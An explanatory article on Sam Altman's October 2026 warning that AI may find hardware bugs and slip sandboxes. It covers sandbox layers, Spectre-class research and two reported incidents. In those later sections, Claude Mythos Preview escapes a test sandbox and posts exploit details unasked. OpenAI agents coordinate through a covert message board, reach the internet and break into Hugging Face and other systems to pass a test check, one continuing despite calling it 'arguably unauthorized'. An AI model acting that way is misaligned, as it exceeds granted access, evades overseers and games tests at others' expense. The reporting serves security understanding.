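# Sam Altman's October 2026 warning that AI is finding hardware-level security bugs

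## Altman's warning and the terms needed to follow it

In late October 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, warned that AI models could find security flaws in computer hardware, which most defences assume is secure. He also warned that people may not be able to keep much more capable models inside a sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer runs software it does not trust. He gave the first warning in a discussion at Stanford's business school, which EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI May Find Hardware Bugs, and Patching May Not Suffice* reported on October 25. He gave the second in a podcast interview published on October 29, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). Both warnings came after the developers of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, released emergency fixes on October 21 for two critical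 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, as Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell* (2026). Site operators around the world took services offline that day as a precaution, according to a newsletter, Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

PHP is ordinary software, so the people who ran affected sites could install a new version. Altman's hardware warning concerns the parts of a computer beneath such software, where flaws are repaired differently and sometimes can't be repaired at all. "Hardware-level bug" is a loose term for a flaw in any of several layers, which different companies control.

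### The layers of a computer

A computer is a stack of layers, each relying on the one below it. The bottom layer is silicon, meaning the chip itself. It contains billions of tiny switches, whose arrangement can't change after the chip leaves the factory. Only the chip's maker can correct a mistake in that arrangement, and only by designing and manufacturing a new chip, which owners of the old one have to buy.

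*Hardware Security Failure Scenarios* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that chips have bugs, some of which compromise security, because engineers create chips with software and chips contain complex encodings such as circuit designs and firmware. People tend to assume that chips are secure because they are solid objects. The report describes 98 scenarios in which a hardware weakness leads to a security failure. These scenarios show what could go wrong, and are not a count of flaws in chips on sale.

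Microcode is the layer just above the silicon. It is a set of low-level instructions that governs how a processor breaks some of its more complicated instructions into smaller steps. The maker can sometimes correct microcode after the processor is sold. Normally nobody else can, because modern processors accept only updates that carry the maker's digital signature. The correction is lost when the power goes off, so a higher layer of the system has to load it again at every start.

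That something is often firmware, the software stored on a device that starts it up before the operating system loads. On a personal computer or server, the main firmware is called BIOS, or UEFI in its newer form. Network cards, disk drives and routers also have firmware. The manufacturer writes the updates, and the owner has to install them, usually with a restart. Many owners never install them, and the manufacturer may have stopped writing updates for an old device.

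A fix for a processor flaw may have to pass through several companies before it reaches a server. Intel released microcode updates for potential flaws in some of its Xeon 6 server processors. MiTAC Computing, which builds servers, then included the updates in its own BIOS firmware. *Intel® Xeon® 6 Processor Firmware Advisory, Aug. 18, 2025* (2025) lists the MiTAC BIOS versions that contain the fix. Each server's owner still had to install that firmware for the fix to take effect.

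The operating system, such as Windows, Linux or Android, comes next. It shares memory, files and processor time among the machine's programs. Its suppliers routinely send out updates, which most home computers install largely automatically. Companies with thousands of machines often test an update before installing it.

Applications, such as browsers, word processors and the PHP software that produces web pages, are at the top. Here the owner has the most control and can act fastest, making quick repairs that are impossible on a chip. In an edited Chinese translation of the podcast, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), Altman describes companies that shut down a service for an hour, used a model to scan and repair it, and put it back online.

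Of the 374 vulnerabilities that Intel patched in 2024, 272 were in software, 81 in firmware and 21, or about one in eighteen, in hardware, according to SecurityWeek's *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024* (2025). Intel's *Proactive Security Assurance* gives the same hardware count and places most of those flaws in its systems on a chip, which combine a processor with other components on one piece of silicon. The true proportion of hardware flaws may be different, because these figures count only flaws that somebody found, and hardware is harder to examine. An update can't rewire a chip, so a patch for a flaw in the silicon changes something in the layers above it so that attackers can no longer reach the flaw or can do less with it.

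### What holds a sandbox together

A sandbox lets someone run a program without trusting it. NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes "a restricted, controlled execution environment" that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any resource it isn't authorised to use. Its standard example is the Java applet, an old type of small program that a web page could run in a visitor's browser without giving it access to the visitor's files.

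A program cannot open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can reject it. A sandbox is essentially a list of requests that the kernel will reject. Linux has had a very strict version since 2005. A program that enters this mode can read and write files it already has open, and it can exit, but it can do almost nothing else. If it tries anything else, the kernel can terminate it immediately.

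The processor stops a program from skipping the request and accessing what it wants directly. It runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, in which certain instructions do not work and a program cannot reach the memory of the kernel or of other programs. The operating system decides which memory each program can use, and the processor enforces those limits.

A virtual machine provides isolation one level below the operating system. Software called a hypervisor imitates a whole computer inside a real one, and the imitation runs its own operating system, called the guest. NIST also counts this as sandboxing, in the sense of isolating each guest from the others and limiting what it can reach. Cloud companies depend on this isolation because they rent virtual machines to unrelated customers whose programs may share one processor. A program that takes over its guest operating system controls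 only the imitated computer, and would still need a flaw in the hypervisor or in something lower to reach the real one. But the hypervisor relies on the processor, just as the kernel does.

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The sandbox usually surrounds the computer that runs those commands, while the model itself generally runs elsewhere, on the developer's servers. So when a model "gets out of its sandbox", this normally means that its commands reached a file, machine or network that was supposed to be off limits, not that the model copied itself somewhere.

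Altman's two warnings are connected because a sandbox is only as reliable as the layers that enforce it. One flaw in a lower layer can weaken every sandbox above it, however carefully built. Intel writes in its security pledge that "if hardware isn't secure, then a system cannot be secure." The logic is right, though Intel sells hardware and has every reason to stress its importance. For example, the Xeon 6 flaws of August 2025 arose in the use of SGX and TDX, two Intel technologies that use the processor itself to wall off sensitive programs and entire virtual machines. According to MiTAC Computing, the flaws could allow escalation of privilege, in which a program gains powers that the owner never gave it.

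However, a flaw in a chip does not necessarily break a sandbox. It does no harm if nothing inside the sandbox can reach it, and a careful builder adds barriers that do not share a weakness. For example, a computer with no network connection does not depend on its processor to keep it off the internet. Nor does a model getting past its limits prove that the hardware is flawed, since somebody may have left a network connection open or a password in a folder.

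### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Computer security terms are easier to learn from an example less abstract than a processor, such as a hotel whose three hundred rooms all have electronic locks from the same manufacturer. Because of a programming mistake, the locks sometimes open for a card that the front desk has cancelled.

That mistake is a vulnerability (also called a "flaw" or "security bug"), which lets someone make the system do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working way to use it, in this case a doctored card that opens any room. A vulnerability may exist in a product for years before anyone has an exploit for it, but AI seems to be shortening that interval. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers with AI assistance turned a two-year-old PHP bug into working exploits in two weeks. A flaw that lets an attacker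 run programs on someone else's machine over a network, as with PHP, is called remote code execution, and in the hotel it would let a thief work the locks from home.

A vulnerability is a zero-day if no fix exists when someone first uses or reveals it. The thief's method would qualify if he started breaking into the rooms before the manufacturer had a fix. It would also qualify if a newspaper published it before then, even if nothing had been stolen.

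A patch is a change to software or firmware that removes a vulnerability. For the hotel, it is a corrected program for the lock. Publishing the patch does not by itself protect any guest, because a member of staff has to install it on each of the three hundred doors. Until that is done, a thief who compares the old program with the new one can work out what the mistake was and use it on the doors that have not been updated.

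Thousands of other hotels have the same lock, and they, the manufacturer and the insurers need to know they are discussing the same mistake. For computer security flaws, a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) makes this possible by giving each entry a number made up of a year and a serial. Chip flaws are numbered the same way. For example, CVE-2017-5754 is a flaw in Intel processors.

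CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. The basic score reflects how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage would follow on an affected system. A flaw that anyone can exploit remotely therefore scores higher than an equally damaging one that requires special access and more effort. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI揪出PHP致命漏洞！全球70%网站深夜爆雷* (2026) reported that the two PHP flaws scored 9.2 each. Intel lists the three processor flaws from January 2018 known as Spectre and Meltdown at 5.6 each. Their lower scores don't mean they were minor, because the basic score leaves out how many machines have a flaw and how hard it is to repair, which are often the most important things to know about a hardware flaw.

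Under coordinated disclosure, the hotel guest who first notices the fault writes to the lock's manufacturer, waits while it prepares a patch, and goes public only once the patch is ready. Intel says its response team works with product engineers to reproduce a reported problem. If they cannot, or if the problem does not affect an Intel product, the team informs the person who reported it and closes the case. Otherwise, the case proceeds to public disclosure, and Intel may share what it knows with customers, other suppliers and even competitors. Telling competitors makes sense because rival products can share a design idea, just as two brands of lock may contain the same circuit board.

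Delaying disclosure protects users only as long as no attacker finds the same flaw in the meantime. According to 凤凰网, the security firm Calif, using an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaws in PHP. Both were on the defenders' side, but if capable models become common, independent discoveries of the same flaw should too, and some of the finders will be attackers.

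### Three meanings of "hardware-level"

So far the hotel's trouble has been in the lock's program. If the program is fine but the bolt's metal is too soft, no update will harden it. The hotel can either replace three hundred bolts or keep paying for a guard in the corridor.

A silicon flaw is a mistake in a chip's design or in how the chip behaves as a physical object. Some silicon flaws open a side channel, which leaks information through a physical effect such as timing rather than through the chip's intended output. Help Net Security's *NIST report on hardware security risks reveals 98 failure scenarios* notes that flaws in chip designs are difficult to fix after production. A full repair requires a new chip. Until then, the chipmaker and operating system developers can guard against the flaw with changes in the layers above the silicon, which may slow the machine down or switch a feature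 off. If AI models are finding unknown flaws of this kind in processors that everyone uses, Altman's warning is as serious as it sounds. Silicon flaws also best fit one of Altman's remarks on the podcast. In 虎嗅网's translation, he relays a worry among security experts that AI might use physics that people do not yet fully understand to find new flaws deep in the hardware.

A microcode flaw is a mistake in the processor's internal instructions. It lies nearly as deep as a flaw in the circuitry and can threaten sandboxes in much the same way, but the chipmaker has a fair chance of correcting it on chips already sold. The hard part is then getting the fix through server makers and operating systems to owners who may not be paying attention.

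Firmware flaws differ from hardware flaws because firmware is software, even though it is built into a device. A model that is good at finding mistakes in PHP should also be good at finding them in a BIOS. If AI discovered many firmware flaws, owners of old routers would be at risk, but the discoveries would not show that the underlying chips are flawed or that AI has acquired a new kind of ability.

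In practice the labels are used loosely. The Xeon 6 notice of August 2025 has "Processor Firmware Advisory" in its title, but the fix was microcode, and MiTAC's customers received it in a BIOS update. Knowing what was updated doesn't identify where the mistake was either, because a maker may use a microcode update to correct the microcode itself or to work around a fault in the silicon. A headline about a patched "hardware bug" could therefore have any of the three meanings, and one has to find out where the mistake was before deciding how it bears on Altman's claim.

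## How researchers find hardware flaws, and why repair is slow (2014 to September 2026)

Processor researchers stopped assuming that hardware is secure long before AI could help them, though most defences may assume it is. Discoveries in 2014 and 2018 showed that an ordinary program could use the normal operation of memory chips and processors to bypass limits that every sandbox depends on. Since then, researchers have kept reporting new flaws of the same kind, often in the defences the industry built against earlier ones.

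### Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown

Rowhammer is a silicon flaw in memory chips, which store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows. As manufacturers packed the rows closer together to fit more memory on a chip, activity in one row began to disturb the charge in the next. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel reported that a program could flip bits in a row without accessing it, by accessing a neighbouring row often enough. They tested 129 memory modules and caused errors in 110.

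In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change data in neighbouring rows, a flaw known as Rowhammer. Programmers had assumed that a program can change only the memory it writes to. The errors looked like a reliability problem at first, but in 2015 Google researchers wrote an exploit that let an ordinary program take control of a Linux machine. Manufacturers couldn't move the rows apart in chips they had already sold, so computer makers sent out firmware updates that renewed the charge in the memory cells more often. This makes errors rarer but uses more power and slows the memory. Memory makers built a protection into the next generation of chips, DDR4, but researchers bypassed it in 2020 and bypassed the protection in some DDR5 memory in 2025.

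Spectre and Meltdown came from the way processors save time. A program's next step often depends on a result that isn't ready yet. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts the likely path and starts work on it, which engineers call speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the work, but traces of it remain, as MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* explains. Data fetched during the discarded work may stay in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor, where it is quicker to reach than other data. It is as if a pharmacist fetched a regular customer's medicine before being asked, put it back when the customer wanted something else, and left the drawer open, so that the next person in the queue could see which drawer it was.

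Chip designers had thought of this machinery as private. It doesn't appear in the instruction set, the published description of what a processor does, so it shouldn't affect the results of a computation. *Triosecuris* (2026), a paper on defences against Spectre, points out that other programs can still detect its effects by timing operations, sometimes from another computer. In a Spectre attack, the attacker influences the processor's predictions so that a trusted program briefly does work it should never do and leaves traces of its secrets. Meltdown relied on a different shortcut. *PerSpectron*, a paper on detecting such attacks, describes how the processor completed its permission checks late, so a program could briefly use data it wasn't allowed to read before the processor refused the request.

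Several teams found these flaws independently within months of one another, although the design practice behind them was about twenty years old. Jann Horn of Google told the chipmakers in June 2017. Researchers at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus Technology were among the others who reached some of the same results. The public learned of the flaws in January 2018.

Operating system developers fixed Meltdown by moving most of the kernel's memory out of the reach of ordinary programs, and Intel corrected the fault in later processors. Spectre has not been fully fixed, because speculation is fundamental to how modern processors work and chipmakers don't plan to eliminate the problem entirely in hardware. They have asked software developers to restrict speculation instead. Browser makers also had to act, because the original Spectre researchers had written a version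 of the attack in JavaScript, the language that web pages use. According to *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), browser makers gave web pages a less precise clock and recommended that browsers run different sites in separate processes.

### Repairs for chips already sold

Repairs for Spectre on existing chips rely on microcode and software. A microcode update may add a command for clearing the processor's stored predictions, which the operating system must then issue at the right moments. Developers can also rebuild their software to avoid the instructions that attackers misuse. Linux developers did this in 2018 against Spectre v2, in which an attacker influences where the processor expects a jump in a program to lead. They replaced many such jumps with a safer sequence called a retpoline.

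These measures slow the processor because they restrict the prediction that made it fast. When Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of the Swiss university ETH Zurich disclosed a variant called Retbleed in 2022, they measured overheads of 14% for AMD's repair and 39% for Intel's. On AMD's Zen 4 processors, the most recently deployed Spectre v2 defences add an average overhead of 33.4% across server workloads, so a company whose servers were already fully busy would need about a third more of them to do the same work. The overhead reaches 114.1% on a benchmark that concentrates on requests to the kernel. A home user who mostly reads web pages would notice far less slowdown.

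Some repairs have had faults of their own. In January 2018 Intel told customers to stop installing its first Spectre microcode because it was making some machines restart unexpectedly. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) describes a fault in the microcode of more recent Intel processors. A command that should have cleared all stored predictions of a certain kind left some in place, so an operating system could follow Intel's instructions and still be exposed.

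Researchers have also defeated defences that worked as designed. Retbleed got past the retpoline on some Intel and AMD processors, and AMD introduced a replacement. In 2023 an ETH Zurich team that again included Wikner and Razavi broke that replacement with an attack called Inception, and AMD switched to a defence called Safe RET. Intel had meanwhile built a barrier into its newer processors to separate predictions made for ordinary programs from those made for the kernel. In *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi showed that the processor could assign a prediction to the wrong side of the barrier because it updates its records with a delay. SecurityWeek reported their claim that Intel's defences had worked for nearly six years until then. That slightly overstates how well the defences had held, since other researchers had found a partial way round the barrier in 2022.

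Researchers also published attacks on the isolation of virtual machines that year. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) summarises VMScape, in which a malicious virtual machine read memory from a program on its host computer, at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. The exposed data included disk encryption keys. Cloud companies use hypervisors to prevent this kind of access. The researchers found that the operating system could stop the attack with little loss of speed in common use.

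Google researchers found that AMD processors improperly checked the digital signature that protects microcode. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reports that the flaw, EntrySign, affected processors from the Zen 1 generation through Zen 5. An attacker first needed administrator rights on the machine. The flaw is therefore harmless to many owners, but not to cloud customers who use AMD's technology to protect a virtual machine from the people who run the server. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and released a firmware fix.

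No update can fix a flaw in code that the factory writes permanently into a chip. The Wikipedia article *Transient execution CPU vulnerability* gives the example of CVE-2019-0090, a flaw in a security component on nearly all Intel chips of the preceding five years, which a firmware update could not fix.

Repair can take even longer when an update has to pass through several companies. Arm supplied a firmware workaround for a flaw in its processor cores that became public on June 9, 2026, and planned to release Linux patches the same day. AMD, which uses Arm cores in some products, could not include the patches in its software package until they were accepted into Linux. AMD's *ARM® CPU Vulnerability* (2026) advised customers who wanted the fix sooner to apply Arm's patches themselves.

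### The Spectre findings of August and September 2026

In *TONTOU*, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) describe a weakness common to many Spectre v2 defences. These defences clear the processor's predictions or isolate them from an attacker's influence, then assume that the predictions stay clean until the processor uses them. But there is always a gap before they are used, and an attacker can contaminate the predictions again during it. The gap in Safe RET lasts only tens of nanoseconds.

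Trujillo and Yan tested two Intel and two AMD processors and could cause wrong predictions in the kernel on chips from both companies. Their complete exploit, on an AMD Zen 2 processor with current Linux defences, read protected memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. Reading a gigabyte at that rate would take almost six years, so an attacker has to know what to look for. They looked for the file that holds the scrambled form of the administrator's password, and found it in five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes on average. An attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine, as a cloud customer or an AI agent that executes commands in a sandbox can. A strict sandbox might still lack something the attack needs.

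Trujillo and Yan notified AMD and Intel on February 5, six months before publication. Both companies confirmed the behaviour but disagreed about what to do. AMD released a patch through Linux. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists the Zen 1 to Zen 4 generations as affected and attributes the problem to the way Linux implements Safe RET. That explanation is accurate but incomplete, because Linux needs Safe RET only because of a silicon flaw that a patch can't remove.

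Intel paid the researchers a bonus and issued no new guidance. In its August 10 security notice, *TONTOU* (2026), Intel relates the finding to variants that its existing guidance covers and says it has seen no complete real-world attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan object that this guidance never mentions their method and that Linux's default defences do not stop it on Intel chips. Intel has a reasonable point that the attack is harder on its processors, since leaking data from them requires conditions that the AMD exploit did not. Repair would also be harder on Intel chips. MIT News reports that cleaning the predictions a second time looks workable on AMD chips but could make the attack more reliable on some Intel ones. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that appears to help.

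VUSec, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, published another Spectre v2 attack on September 29. It involves just-in-time compilers, which browsers use to run web pages quickly. These compilers translate a program into machine instructions as it runs, and reuse memory from instructions that are no longer needed. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) shows that a processor may keep predictions about the old instructions after new ones replace them, and briefly act on those predictions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that chips from all three companies are affected.

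On modern Intel processors, VUSec's exploit could read any part of memory at 8 bytes per second, even with all the enabled defences in place. That was fast enough to obtain the administrator's scrambled password in three to five minutes, according to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), a Russian report. The compiler that VUSec attacked is part of the Linux kernel, which uses it, among other things, to filter requests from sandboxed programs. The attack therefore used a component that helps enforce sandboxes to read memory that sandboxes are meant to protect. VUSec judged an attack on Firefox feasible but did not complete one. Its attempt on a sandbox in Oracle's GraalVM, a system for running programs in several languages, failed because the software's own activity erased the predictions too soon.

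The hardware makers told VUSec that protections already existed and that software should use them. Linux developers had added a fix in early July, nearly three months before the announcement, and they also added it to older versions as far back as 6.6, from 2023. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity at 5.5, almost the same as Intel's score for Spectre and Meltdown. Oracle made the location of compiled code less predictable, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is prioritizing keeping different sites in separate processes.

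Chipmakers often respond to such reports by pointing to existing advice. In August 2026, AMD classed a different side channel, which affects all Zen processors, as a variant of known techniques and recommended that programmers follow established practices. The classification may be correct, but the recommendation leaves thousands of software developers to protect their own programs.

That work continues because old chips stay in use. The Zen 1 processors in AMD's August bulletin first went on sale in 2017, before the public had heard of Spectre. In 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, began assuming in its accounts that its servers would last six years instead of four, and many smaller organisations keep machines longer. Even if a chipmaker corrects a flaw in next year's design, chips with that flaw may therefore remain in use well into the 2030s. Intel warns that its products may not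 receive security updates after their servicing period ends.

### What it takes to find a silicon flaw

Anyone, including an AI model, can read the source code of PHP and of much firmware. That firmware includes EDK II, which many makers use as a base for their UEFI firmware and in which AI has already helped to find a flaw. Processor designs, however, are mostly secret. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhu and Biondi, 2025) examines two prediction features that it calls "widely implemented but underdocumented". Researchers usually have to work out how such features behave from outside, by running small test programs and timing the results. Christopher Domas took this approach in 2017 with a program that searched processors for instructions missing from the manuals, and found some. In August 2026 he reported another finding, in older AMD processors.

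Hardware experiments are slow because they need the real chip, whereas a tester can copy a web application onto a thousand rented machines and try something different on each. A result from one processor also may not hold for its successor. Trujillo and Yan could manipulate the processor's predictions on AMD's Zen 2, but the same method failed on Zen 4. One of Intel's built-in protections, nominally the same across generations, held on one generation they tested and failed on another. Measurements are also noisy, so the researchers restarted the AMD machine after every attempt.

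Few people combine the necessary skills in chip design, operating systems and statistics, and the same researchers often work on several of the discoveries. Wikner and Razavi worked on Retbleed, Inception and Branch Privilege Injection. Trujillo led the research on Inception at ETH Zurich. The MIT exploit of 2026 revived Inception against the defence AMD had adopted to stop it.

A capable model could make this expertise less rare by writing the test programs, searching the kernel for code that an attacker might misuse, and looking for patterns in the measurements. It would still need access to the chips, and without the manufacturer's help it would have little more information about their circuits than an outside researcher does. Chipmakers can give a model the full design, so they may be better placed than attackers to benefit.

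There is no sign that AI had this role in the MIT or Amsterdam work. Trujillo and Yan mention no AI tool in their acknowledgments or their discussion of research ethics, and VUSec's description of Branch Target Reuse doesn't credit one. Researchers may use a coding assistant without mentioning it, so this doesn't prove that they worked without one. But people found Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown before any language model could have helped, and by October 2026 specialists had good reason to expect more flaws in the same families. It would have been surprising for a model to find one largely by itself, or to find a kind of silicon flaw that these specialists had not thought to look for.

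## Models that left their test environments (April to early October 2026)

By the spring of 2026, AI models could find serious flaws in the software above the chip, including the operating systems that enforce sandboxes. On April 7 Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes Claude, announced a model so good at this that it did not plan to release it publicly. Over the next six months, both companies disclosed that their models had attacked or misused other people's systems during tests. Some of those models had broken out of a sandbox, while others had been given internet access, by mistake or on purpose.

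### Claude Mythos Preview and the drive to patch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the new model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that many other programs rely on. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

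Of the three examples, the Linux result matters most for sandboxes because they depend on the kernel, though a strict sandbox might have kept a program from reaching those particular flaws. All three are in software, although Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips, were among the first companies to get access to the model.

Developers had patched these flaws by the time of the announcement, so outsiders could examine them. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint it could later use to prove it had known the details in April. At that point, outsiders largely had to trust the company's total of "thousands".

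Anthropic wanted defenders to use the model before other developers built one like it. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic reported that by May 22 it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It said progress had once depended on how fast people could find flaws, but now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations. Altman referred to this episode in his October remarks.

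Anthropic's Mythos Preview had also escaped a test sandbox, though researchers had told it to try. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model got out of a restricted environment using what Anthropic called a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, and that the researcher in charge learned of this from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of what it had done on several obscure websites. These posts are evidence of a problem separate from the model's skill at escaping, since a model that exceeds its instructions can do harm with whatever access it has.

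### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models left a sandbox without being told to. OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack software so it could decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that university researchers had published in May. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that each task requires the model to produce a working exploit for a real vulnerability in well-known software. In the researchers' own tests, Mythos Preview had done best with 157 successes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come second with 120.

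The break-in involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company calls Internal Model 1 and never intended to release. Most of the activity came from Internal Model 1. Many copies of these models worked at once as agents, each on its own task.

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally stop its models from carrying out dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to know the most they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that accompany its products. The company did not monitor the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, although it did so for many other internal uses.

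The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install ready-made software through Artifactory, a program from the company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch that software, so the agents' isolation depended on it.

#### The warnings before July

Agents had begun to misuse Artifactory two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, a training run on May 8 unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which relied on files from the internet that the agent could not open. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether others had a file it needed. More notes followed, and Artifactory became a message board for agents that should have been working separately. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet. An OpenAI team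 noticed both the messages and the forbidden access at about that time.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued until the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and reported one to JFrog. The leaders of the response still did not understand what the message board meant, and tests resumed on July 7.

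#### What the agents reached

The agents were back on the internet by July 8, through another flaw in Artifactory. On July 9, two of them separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls then stopped one of these agents from going online, but it got past them through Artifactory. OpenAI says the agents got out mainly through Artifactory's flaws, so the barrier that failed was ordinary software rather than a chip.

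Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, and the agents inferred that it might hold the answers to their tasks. On July 10 one of them found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset. Between July 11 and 13, agents used such credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its servers. They gained full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with the models and datasets the company offers to the public.

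Agents also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. According to OpenAI (2026), its models used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. From July 13, the agents also gained access to OpenAI's own networks, where they eventually gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

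Much of this effort could not have improved the agents' scores. Most agents had already worked out the correct answers from material online. But they had also read that the published version of ExploitGym checks how a model obtained its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to pass that check, which OpenAI's version did not include. The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. Of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

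One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on, while another described the activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to join. An agent that had paused over whether its next step was allowed continued when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. OpenAI had trained some models to work in teams, and believes the habit spread to settings where they should have worked alone.

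#### Who noticed, and what changed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using AI tools that sort through its security records. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to the police. To reconstruct the attack, it had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own computers. When Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, it did not know whose model was responsible.

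OpenAI's decisive alert came on July 19, six days after the main intrusion. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and admitted its role on July 21. In that first announcement, it said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the July 19 alert. The June 27 alarm and the May sightings became public only with the full account on August 26.

The company locked away Internal Model 1 and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned such run was still on hold in late August. It began building sandboxes in which compromising one service would not be enough to reach the internet. It also required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes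 that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would do against an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym tests when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A model's skill therefore does not alone determine how dangerous a test will be, because the same model can behave very differently under different rules.

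### The dispute over what the incident meant

Some security specialists blamed the sandbox. On July 22 Willison quoted the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believed an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could escape this kind of sandbox and hack into most networks. "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes," Ptacek wrote.

OpenAI's later disclosures support Ptacek's low opinion of the sandbox. Many agents shared one set of Artifactory credentials, only one service separated them from the internet, and staff let a run continue after tracing an alarm to it. These design and management failures would have been dangerous with a less capable model too. Some of what followed also took little skill, such as using credentials that people had left in public.

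There is less evidence that a 2025 model could have carried out the whole attack. The agents found several unknown flaws in two other companies' products, and OpenAI says they did so without the source code of the systems they attacked. ExploitGym's results also suggest a wide gap between models. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, while every combination of model and software outside the top three solved fewer than 15. The comparison is imperfect because ExploitGym tests whether models can write exploits for difficult targets, while Ptacek was talking about most networks, many of which are easier to enter. Running an older model in a copy of the July sandbox would be a fairer test.

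Other critics doubted OpenAI's motives. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, saw a familiar sales technique. In 2019 OpenAI had called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft followed. Thickstun argued that investors hear such warnings as evidence of power. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and former hacker, told Straight Arrow that the July statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

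Evidence from outside OpenAI supports its story, even if the company benefits from telling it. Willison pointed out that if the incident were a stunt, Hugging Face would have to have taken part. Hugging Face had reported an attack by an unknown party five days before OpenAI came forward, and it published its own 23-page reconstruction later in July. The August account is also poor advertising, since it describes repeated warnings that OpenAI missed or underestimated. The doubters had a better case about the first announcement, which focused on the models' abilities and left out those warnings.

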